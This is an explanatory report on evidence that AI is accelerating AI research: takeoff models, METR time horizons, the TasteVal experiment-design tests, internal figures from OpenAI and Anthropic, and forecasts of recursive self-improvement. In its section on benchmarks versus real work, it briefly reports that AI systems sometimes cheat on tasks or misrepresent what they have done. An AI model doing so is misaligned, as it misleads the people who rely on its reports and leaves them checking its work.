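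For capability, Tadepalli needs to know what share of research AI can do, which nobody has measured directly. Tadepalli instead uses AI's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. Tadepalli assumes AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and estimates from the lengths of tasks in METR's tests that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

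On these figures, each doubling of research effort cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5. Because the tasks are complements, this raises the limit that human tasks place on research by a factor of 11, which corresponds to capability returns of 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22).

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only the capability returns exceeded 1 in 37%, meaning that AI learned new tasks quickly enough but didn't become efficient quickly enough. Only the efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 7%, and neither did in the other 7%.

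The share of work that only humans can do has been shrinking more than three times as fast as an explosion requires, while efficiency has barely kept up with the growth in research effort. Efficiency is therefore the more likely limit, and its returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

The capability estimate relies on a 60% figure that comes from just 15 tasks, all of which took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had used all the tasks longer than an hour, the capability returns would have fallen to about 1.4, which is still above 1. A more serious weakness is that METR's tasks have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope. Choosing a research direction has neither, and it could stay difficult for AI however long its time horizon becomes.

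A small error in the efficiency estimate could change the conclusion. The estimate averages four measurements of how fast efficiency has grown, which differ by more than a factor of ten. The measurement best suited to the model comes from the falling cost of running openly available models, and it alone gives efficiency returns of 1.36. The lowest gives about 0.1. If Tadepalli had counted experiment compute as well as staff, research inputs would have grown faster and the returns would have been only 0.8.

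The 49% is how often an explosion occurs across inputs chosen to cover the published evidence. As Tadepalli points out, it isn't the probability that one will happen. The model omits compute for experiments, which may be the biggest obstacle to an explosion. It also omits AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make an explosion more likely.

### How tasks, compute and data could break the loop

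AI may be much better at improving some parts of an AI system than others. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute in a training run. If AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one but can't improve the other, the run still needs about half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the easy gains run out. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If a program already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed, it can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

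For acceleration to continue, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli's capability returns suggest it might, and Chan and colleagues cite a model in which an explosion happens even though some tasks always remain for people. But they add that there is no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much those tasks would slow everything else.

**Compute.** A shortage of compute could limit experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests, and it could also reduce the value of new algorithms. Tadepalli's lowest measurement of efficiency growth comes from research that retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. That research accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023 at the scale of the largest models. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as training runs get larger,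 and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. If most new algorithms also help more at larger scales, a company with fixed compute would gain little from discovering more of them.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Further efficiency gains don't raise capability until the company gets more compute.

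However, developers may have found algorithms that favour large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. A company with fixed compute would have reason to look for algorithms that work well at its current scale, as many university researchers already do. AI researchers could also get better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones. If a run at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. This would sustain the loop only if predictions kept improving, because each improvement gives a one-time boost.

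The other remedy is to buy more chips, but that is slower and depends on building data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in AI software might come from better data. If so, a huge number of AI researchers would help only as far as they could produce or find better data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

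AI systems can generate their own training data in fields where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. AI research shares some of this advantage, since an AI system can change a training method, run it and see whether the result improves. However, some improvements to training data, such as removing duplicated text, can be made only once.

A shortage of data might therefore slow progress in some fields without stopping the loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow capabilities could improve faster and faster while the broad ones kept their old pace. That would be an explosion in AI research, but it would lead quickly to superintelligence only if the better algorithms also let AI learn from much less data.

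### Which measurements would help most

In Tadepalli's model, knowing exactly how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. AI companies could help reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much compute they used to train recent models, because outside estimates have become much less certain since 2024.

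That ranking excludes experiment compute because the model omits it. Since Whitfill and Wu's two estimates lead to opposite conclusions, a reliable value of σ could be at least as informative. The companies would also need to reveal how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much is spent running AI researchers.

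The most direct test of σ would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the human researchers with AI systems. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If they expected little from extra researchers alone but a lot from both together, compute would probably be a serious bottleneck.

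Managers may guess badly, though, particularly about workforces thousands of times larger than any they have run. Small experiments are similarly limited because they can't show whether a new algorithm still works in the largest training runs. A test at that scale takes about as much compute as training a leading model, so only a few companies can run one.

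## Tests of AI systems on research tasks

Tadepalli had to use the length of the tasks AI completes to infer how much research it can do, and the AI Futures Project had to guess how quickly AI acquires research taste. Researchers can test both abilities by giving AI systems and human experts the same work. In these tests, AI has improved very quickly on tasks that a computer can score but is still weak on tasks that people have to judge.

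### How METR measures time horizons

METR tests AI agents on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can check whether an agent has succeeded. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled contractors to do each task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it often uses an expert's estimate.
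2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time people take to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 0.6, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of about 70 minutes, a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

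The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

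The contractors were also new to each project, so a two-hour time horizon probably represents less than two hours of work for an employee who already knows the code.

### How fast time horizons have grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the best models' 50% time horizon, the length of task in human working time that they complete half the time, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. Growth has been faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 revision, put the doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. It attributed the faster growth to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of their compute.

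The slowdown hadn't appeared by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest update gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra had expected the best time horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

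The estimates became much less precise as models improved. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

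Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.2, but its 80% time horizon is only 6% longer. Part of the increase in the 50% horizon may be noise, because METR was running out of tasks that agents fail, and it needs plenty of them to find the task length at which an agent fails half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR had few very long tasks and had often estimated how long they take humans. METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

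Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore used an extended set of tasks for the November update, including some that would take people far longer. The longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable systems, but the times people would need for them are still largely estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans would affect its results. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one contractor and another would make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the time horizons by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow. An error that grows with task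 length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its best contractors, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

Equal steps on the scale may also not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Crossing this easy stretch may explain some of the earlier growth, but it can't explain growth since o3, because o3 was already past it.

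A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, or 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would reach a time horizon of a working year by about July 2028. Chan and colleagues likewise mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. But a 50% chance of finishing a well-defined project falls short of automating research, which also involves deciding what to try.

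### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems design experiments and learn from the results. In each of eight tasks, the model describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports back, and the model then chooses the next experiment. The model can use up to 40 hours of computing. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a model can't score well just by being a better programmer.

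The tasks are secret, to keep solutions out of later models' training data, but Jaffe and Sherburn published an unused example. The researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must select the 500 million that would best train a small language model. This means deciding how much text to take from each language, how to recognise good pages and whether to repeat them where they are scarce.

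Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field, then gave them the same coding agent and the same limits. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient.

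The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's results often differ greatly between them. There were three experts per task on average, so "the best expert" is a lower standard than it may sound.

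The quality of the final results shows no such acceleration. A model's improvement over a weak starting solution, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two findings are compatible. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining a few points, a slightly better model might reach the same score in half the time. So the three-month doubling means that models are saving more and more compute in reaching results that experts can also achieve. These savings still matter for takeoff if experiments are the main bottleneck.

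None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a truly new idea. The better ones mostly combined published methods. The experts' submissions contained no new ideas either, which weakens the evidence that AI is less inventive than they are. Of the experts' submissions, 72% combined existing methods, 20% tuned a standard method and 8% modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something. The experts were better at telling real gains from chance. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas the model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

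The tasks also provide a quick and reliable score after every experiment, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 went from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. The experts were never tested with the scoring method hidden, so they might have slowed down too. With only four tasks, the drop also isn't statistically significant. An older model, Opus 4.5, fell by a similar proportion, so there is no sign that the trend would be slower without clear scores.

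A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Models might do much better if they could spend as much as the experts. METR (2026) proposes measuring this directly with an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people are more cost-effective than AI. Its test case is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour.

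More thinking may also replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting, and it was 1.38 times as efficient but cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency gain is 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no improvement. A reliable result of this kind would help settle the dispute about whether labour can substitute for compute.

### What TasteVal implies for the feedback loop

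Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into two of the takeoff models. In the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings, the estimate raises from 51% to 88% the chance that improvements in taste alone would keep accelerating research. The median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028.

In the other model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the loop was too weak to sustain itself because each point of AI capability made research only about 9% more productive. They didn't include taste. On TasteVal, each extra point on the same capability index makes experimental compute go about 16% further. Adding this effect would make the loop self-sustaining across most of the range they consider plausible, if AI directed all the experiments and no money went to human researchers. If a third of spending still went to people, the loop would be self-sustaining only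 in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations. The extrapolations assume that what helps on one chip helps equally on thousands and, for the AI Futures Model, that models are improving as fast at choosing research problems as at choosing experiments. TasteVal sets the problem in advance, so it provides no evidence on the second assumption. The results are evidence for fast takeoff, but weaker evidence than the change from 51% to 88% suggests.

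### Predicting results and writing papers

A researcher who can predict the outcome of an experiment doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from simply repeating the last score and the smallest error possible given random variation. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030. Their predictions are improving much more slowly than their efficiency, so better prediction probably isn't the main reason they need fewer experiments.

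Choosing between ideas is easier than predicting exact scores, and Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which ideas would work. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes an Anthropic test in which models proposed the next step in real research sessions. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal was judged better than the human researcher's in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. Judgments about which step looks better are weaker evidence than results showing which step worked better.

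AI did less well at choosing between whole projects. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The task was to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agreed with the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time, and models did worse. However, only the human researchers could discuss and revise their choices. Experts also often disagree about which research is worth doing, since their agreement rate was 77% and guessing would give 50%. Because the test measures agreement with experts, a model with better judgement than theirs could score badly.

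AI can also carry out a small research project from start to finish. Chan and colleagues describe an early system that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually accept more preliminary work than the conferences themselves, so this shows that AI can produce a competent paper but doesn't show that it can produce an important one. In another case, AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety problem than human experts had.

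### Developers with and without AI

METR has also tested whether AI makes people faster. In a 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. The slowdown is out of date because the trial used models from early 2025, but the developers' mistake about it is still a reason to doubt what engineers report about their own productivity.

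METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up in which newer models made developers materially faster, and explains why METR no longer trusts the method. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they didn't want to do that work without AI. The true gain was therefore probably larger than the data showed. For example, if a developer withholds the three tasks out of ten that AI would speed up most, the trial measures only the other seven. Many developers also now run several agents at once. If three agents finish three tasks in the same hour, it is unclear whether each task took an hour or twenty minutes.

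### The gap between benchmarks and real work

An AI agent can pass an automatic check without doing the job well. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems, and an agent solves a problem if its code passes certain tests. METR reported in one of its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed. An agent might fix many of the flaws in these solutions if it got feedback, but someone would have to provide it.

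The difference looks larger inside AI companies. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by estimating each model's time horizon on METR's tasks from its general capability score. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

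These ratios compare an extrapolation with a measurement, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If time horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, AI would reach any given level on real work about 18 months later than on METR's tasks. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer, but four months is a short period to extrapolate from.

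Current models fail at some ordinary professional work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. AI systems also sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, so people have to spend time checking their work. Yet METR reported in April 2026 that agents could already complete some coding tasks that take people weeks. How long a task takes people is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to whether AI can do it.

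METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, which is part of METR's job. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, but METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

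One likely reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning works best on answers a computer can check, whereas a new research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Companies could therefore automate most of the work and still depend on a few people to choose what to work on. How much that would slow takeoff depends on how often they have to choose and how far a bad choice sets the research back.

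Long projects are also hard to use as tests because people have to do the same project for comparison. If a human team needs six months, the best AI system's time horizon will roughly triple in that time at the current rate. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on work that is hard to check.

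## Measurements inside AI companies

AI companies can directly observe how AI affects real research, because their own researchers use it all day. They have records of the code those researchers write, the experiments they run, and the capabilities of each new model, including models that nobody outside the company has tried.

### Code, agents and experiments

Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic also says that Claude writes 80% of the company's code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

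Kwa (2026) used the eightfold increase in code to estimate how much more research each person gets done. In a simple model, coding might account for a third of the value of research. Eight times as much code, with the same amount of everything else, then multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. Kwa found that output more than doubled in every model, assuming a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. But AI may write wordier code. If it needs two lines where a person needed one, the real increase in code is fourfold, and output in the example rises by a factor of only about 1.6. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

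Some of the extra code also does things that weren't worth doing before. In an earlier study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27% of their work with Claude, including exploratory projects and "nice-to-have" tools, would not otherwise have been done. Most employees said at the time that they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

Anthropic has also let agents run a research project on their own. The Next Web describes nine agents that proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings on an AI safety problem. They closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the humans, and the computing cost about $18,000. Progress on the task could be measured with a score, and AI does best on problems of that kind.

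OpenAI published more detailed figures in September. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August. Before June, the agents had worked less than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

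Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the ratio as three days of research output for each human day. But the ratio measures how long the agents run, so an agent that spends a day making no progress counts as much as one that finds a serious bug. Agent use has grown far faster than anyone thinks research output has. According to OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

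The number of experiments per researcher is a more relevant measure. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown a lot. Agents now do much of the troubleshooting too, and one team stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments because so few came.

People still provide most of the direction, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. The agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes required at least one human intervention. OpenAI believes it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

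In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and over the following week the number of chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to work on other models. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, as one would expect if compute limits research, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how useful those experiments were.

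### How much faster the staff feel

Companies also ask their employees how much AI helps. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion based on other evidence.

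Workers' estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. People do more of the tasks that have become quick, which aren't always the ones they most needed to do.

Anthropic's fourfold figure from the spring has the same problem. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, read literally, the figure means AI helps the company as much as if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. The post calls an uplift that large very unlikely. By October, staff in informal polls on the company's chat system put the figure at about 12. Both figures are staff members' impressions of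 their own work, and the developers in METR's 2025 trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work. METR saw test results for unreleased models but didn't try the models itself.

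The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic added hundreds of tests, mostly its own, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation behind the original index. The index uses a method from exam statistics to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, based on which models did well on which tests. METR compared how fast scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

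| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in one. The interval around this estimate is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Most of the METR team, but not all, shared the overall judgement.

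Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The newer internal models lie too high to fit that pattern. They also raised the estimate, which had been about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's recent model reports.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The first is a serious possibility, since any slow stretch before October 2025 makes later progress look like an acceleration. A change in training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump on public measures, followed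 by a trend two to three times as steep.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. It thinks other factors unrelated to AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On that estimate, Anthropic was progressing at 2 times its old pace and would have progressed at 1.2 times without AI, so AI multiplied its rate of progress by about 1.7.

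The 80% is a guess, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure. One researcher told METR that colleagues now test many ideas they would have skipped when each took a day or two to code. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

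All these figures concern well-specified tasks. The index could keep climbing at twice its old pace without much improvement in research judgement. If judgement is what limits research once AI does the rest of the work, the index is a poor guide to what happens next.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

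Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement. METR controlled its own conclusions and disclosed its conflicts of interest. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

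The evidence also comes from one company. In its September report, OpenAI does not estimate how much faster its models are improving, and it warns that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as the numbers of agents and experiments it reports.

### Anthropic's threshold and its August report

A factor of 2 has a special significance for Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions:

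1. Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, not to more compute or other inputs.

Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

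That is plausible but not certain. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI mattered, while METR used the average pace over a nineteen-month period. If those months were unusually slow for Anthropic, the company could be improving its models at twice METR's baseline but less than twice its own fastest earlier pace.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks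 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to care about the number. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR's findings appeared as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. Investors may like to hear that a company is speeding up. But a company that admits crossing its own danger threshold invites scrutiny, and in August the public wording was more reassuring than the private wording. Because these incentives could push the figure up or down, readers can't correct for them simply by assuming it is too high.

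### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of 2.

AI capabilities improve through better software, meaning better algorithms, and more training compute. Compute has not been growing faster than before, so software must account for all of the acceleration. If software normally supplies half of progress, it must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace, because half of 3 plus half of 1 is 2. If it normally supplies two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

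**From software to labour.** Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra uses a standard economic model where doubling both labour and experiment compute doubles research effort, and assumes that the two matter equally. Doubling labour alone multiplies effort by only the square root of 2. With the same compute, labour must therefore become 4 to 9 times as productive to make software improve 2 to 3 times as fast.

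Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra guesses that after several months, maintaining it might require an uplift of about 10.

Cotra uses "tenfold uplift" to mean the equivalent of giving each researcher ten working days for every calendar day. Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, because they would have to divide the work.

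The answer is very sensitive to the first two steps. If software supplies half of normal progress, and AI is responsible for the whole acceleration, the required uplift before any allowance for harder ideas is:

| Speed of overall progress | Speed of software progress | Uplift if labour is half of research effort | Uplift if labour is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
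| 2 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 125 |

METR wouldn't be surprised by any of the speeds in the table's first column. A third is roughly labour's share of OpenAI's research spending. Cotra finds it striking that the estimate of 10 is so close to the 12 from Anthropic's staff polls. But the table's values range from 2.6 to 125, so almost any answer from the staff would have matched some version of the argument.

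The third step may be the weakest. Suppose software has improved at three times its old pace for three months, which puts it six months ahead. If efficiency normally doubles every 4.5 months, it is now about 2.5 times as high as it would otherwise be. In the standard growth equation with λ and β both equal to 1, keeping up the pace then takes 2.5 times as much research effort. Doubling labour alone raises effort by a factor of only the square root of 2, so this takes 6.3 times as much labour. The required uplift therefore rises from 9 to about 57, which hardly anyone would believe. Either ideas are getting harder to find more slowly than this, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the strongest effects are very recent.

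The chain is more useful for working backwards from the rate of progress to the uplift. A fourfold uplift, which Redwood Research doubted, would make software improve twice as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. So if METR's central estimate is right and AI is the main cause, those who were sceptical in the spring probably underestimated how much AI would help researchers by the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

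### Does a doubled pace lead to superintelligence within a year?

Cotra's subtitle reads, "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year." Mowshowitz similarly writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

A fast takeoff requires the speedup in AI research to compound. In their *AI 2027* forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence would take humans working alone 118 years. If software kept improving at a constant three times the human pace, the same work would take about 39 years.

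A one-off speed-up need not compound, and it might not last. Suppose AI made every researcher ten times as productive and then stopped getting better at research. Progress would jump, then gradually slow to its old pace as ideas became harder to find. Under the same assumptions as in the 57-fold example, software would end up about 3.2 times as efficient as it would have been otherwise, a gain equal to less than eight months of ordinary software progress.

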